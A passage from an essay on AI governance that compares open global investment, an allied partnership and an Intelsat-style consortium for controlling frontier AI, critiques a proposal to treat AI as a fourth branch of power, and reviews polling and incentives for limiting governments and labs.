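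Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought it closer to Bostrom's design, but the founders' company still holds a majority of the votes on most matters. Selling shares to many investors spreads the profits but not necessarily the control. A version of Bostrom's plan with only one AGI company would concentrate control further, because governments would help that company get ahead of its rivals and might waive antitrust law for it. Bostrom doesn't say whether he prefers one company or several.

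The US government's promise not to seize the company is also hard to make credible. Bostrom proposes putting some of the data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. Those governments would have leverage even if the United States kept its promise, and Amodei has the same worry about large data centres in the Gulf.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. It would begin with a pilot project and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. An international agency would check each country's regulation, and countries that failed the check would be barred from importing advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled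 dual-use nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Controlling chips would restrain firms very effectively, because a lab cannot train a frontier model without them. It would restrain the United States only if the allies were willing to use their position in the supply chain. The only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, for example, is Dutch. Absorbing the other projects would also remove the competitors best able to expose abuse.

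In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar sketched an AGI consortium modeled on Intelsat, which the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they invested. The United States started with a share of about 61% but accepted a smaller one as more countries joined. In the AGI version, the United States would have just over half the votes, and major decisions would need a larger majority. The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need other members' support to pass one.

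| Design | Who owns it | Who decides | Who could defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Investors and states worldwide | Directors and voting shareholders, under the host's laws | The host government, by seizing the company; founders, by keeping the votes |
| Allied partnership | Allied governments and companies | The partners, led by the United States | The United States, by shutting allies out; allies, by withholding equipment |
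| Intelsat-style consortium | Member states and other investors | Members, by weighted vote | The United States, by taking over facilities on its soil; members, by building a rival |

In theory, the consortium looks best at restraining both governments and firms, because no company would control it and no government could make the biggest decisions alone. But it would also require the leading country to give up the most. Satellites were easier to share than AI would be, because a country that left Intelsat with its technical secrets could not use them to overpower the others. Bostrom's plan restrains governments less, but it could start sooner because it is much closer to what already exists.

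### AI as a fourth holder of power

All three designs assume that whoever controls an AI system's owner also controls the system. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) questions this by treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth holder of power, alongside people, states and businesses. It considers five kinds of power: economic, physical, the authority to make decisions, control over knowledge, and control over the stories people believe. An AI system that screens job applicants or benefit claims already exercises some of these with little human involvement. The paper does not claim that AI systems are conscious or deserve legal rights. It proposes institutions in which all four holders of power check one another, as the branches of government do.

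Treating AI as an actor in its own right helps with harms that nobody chose and that come from many separate automated decisions. But a court can check a president because the president can't rewrite the judges' opinions, whereas a lab can retrain its model. An AI system that its owner can change at will is not a separate branch. Making it independent would mean giving up the ability to correct it, which could be more dangerous than the abuse it was meant to prevent. Calling AI an actor might also give officials and executives something else to blame.

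### Whom the public trusts

Americans distrust the government and companies about equally on AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in 2025, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The three-point gap doesn't show which side people trust more, because regulating AI and developing it are different jobs. In the same survey, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far.

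Trust in the government also depends on who runs it, so surveys of that trust partly measure opinion of the president. In March 2025 Pew asked roughly 3,600 Americans how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 44% trusted it while 47% did not. Two months after a Republican president took office, 54% of Republicans trusted it, compared with 36% of Democrats.

The June 2026 survey that found support for Sanders's 50% transfer measured views on who should get the gains, not whom people trust. Someone could support the transfer and still not want the president to control the shares. The polls suggest that voters would support limits on both governments and firms, but they give little guidance on who should enforce them.

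### Why the powerful might accept limits

Most of the people who would have to adopt these limits would be restrained by them. Congress and the president would write the rules on government use of AI, and labs have a large say in the rules that govern them. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* cites unnamed sources who told the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the Senate bill on hold. The company reportedly wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to block models. After June, Anthropic had good reason to fear such a power, but few companies can hold up a bill that would regulate them.

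Each side might still accept limits for fear of the other. A lab may prefer a strict statute to another unexplained letter from the government, and officials may prefer a clear power to one that a court could strike down. Political parties can reason the same way. Suppose a party values unchecked power over the labs at 10 when it governs and at −30 when its opponents do. If *p* is the chance that its opponents win the next election, the expected value of unchecked power is 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 25%. A party that faces close elections should therefore vote to limit its own president.

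Fear can also lead governments and labs to strike a bargain that harms everyone else. The FRONTIER Act gives labs relief from state laws and excludes the government's own lawful activities from its definition of catastrophe, which weakens a check on each side. Citizens can influence such negotiations only through their votes. The fear also fades if one side expects to remain dominant. A lab that believed its next model would put it permanently ahead, or a president who did not expect to leave office, would have little reason to accept limits that both might welcome today.
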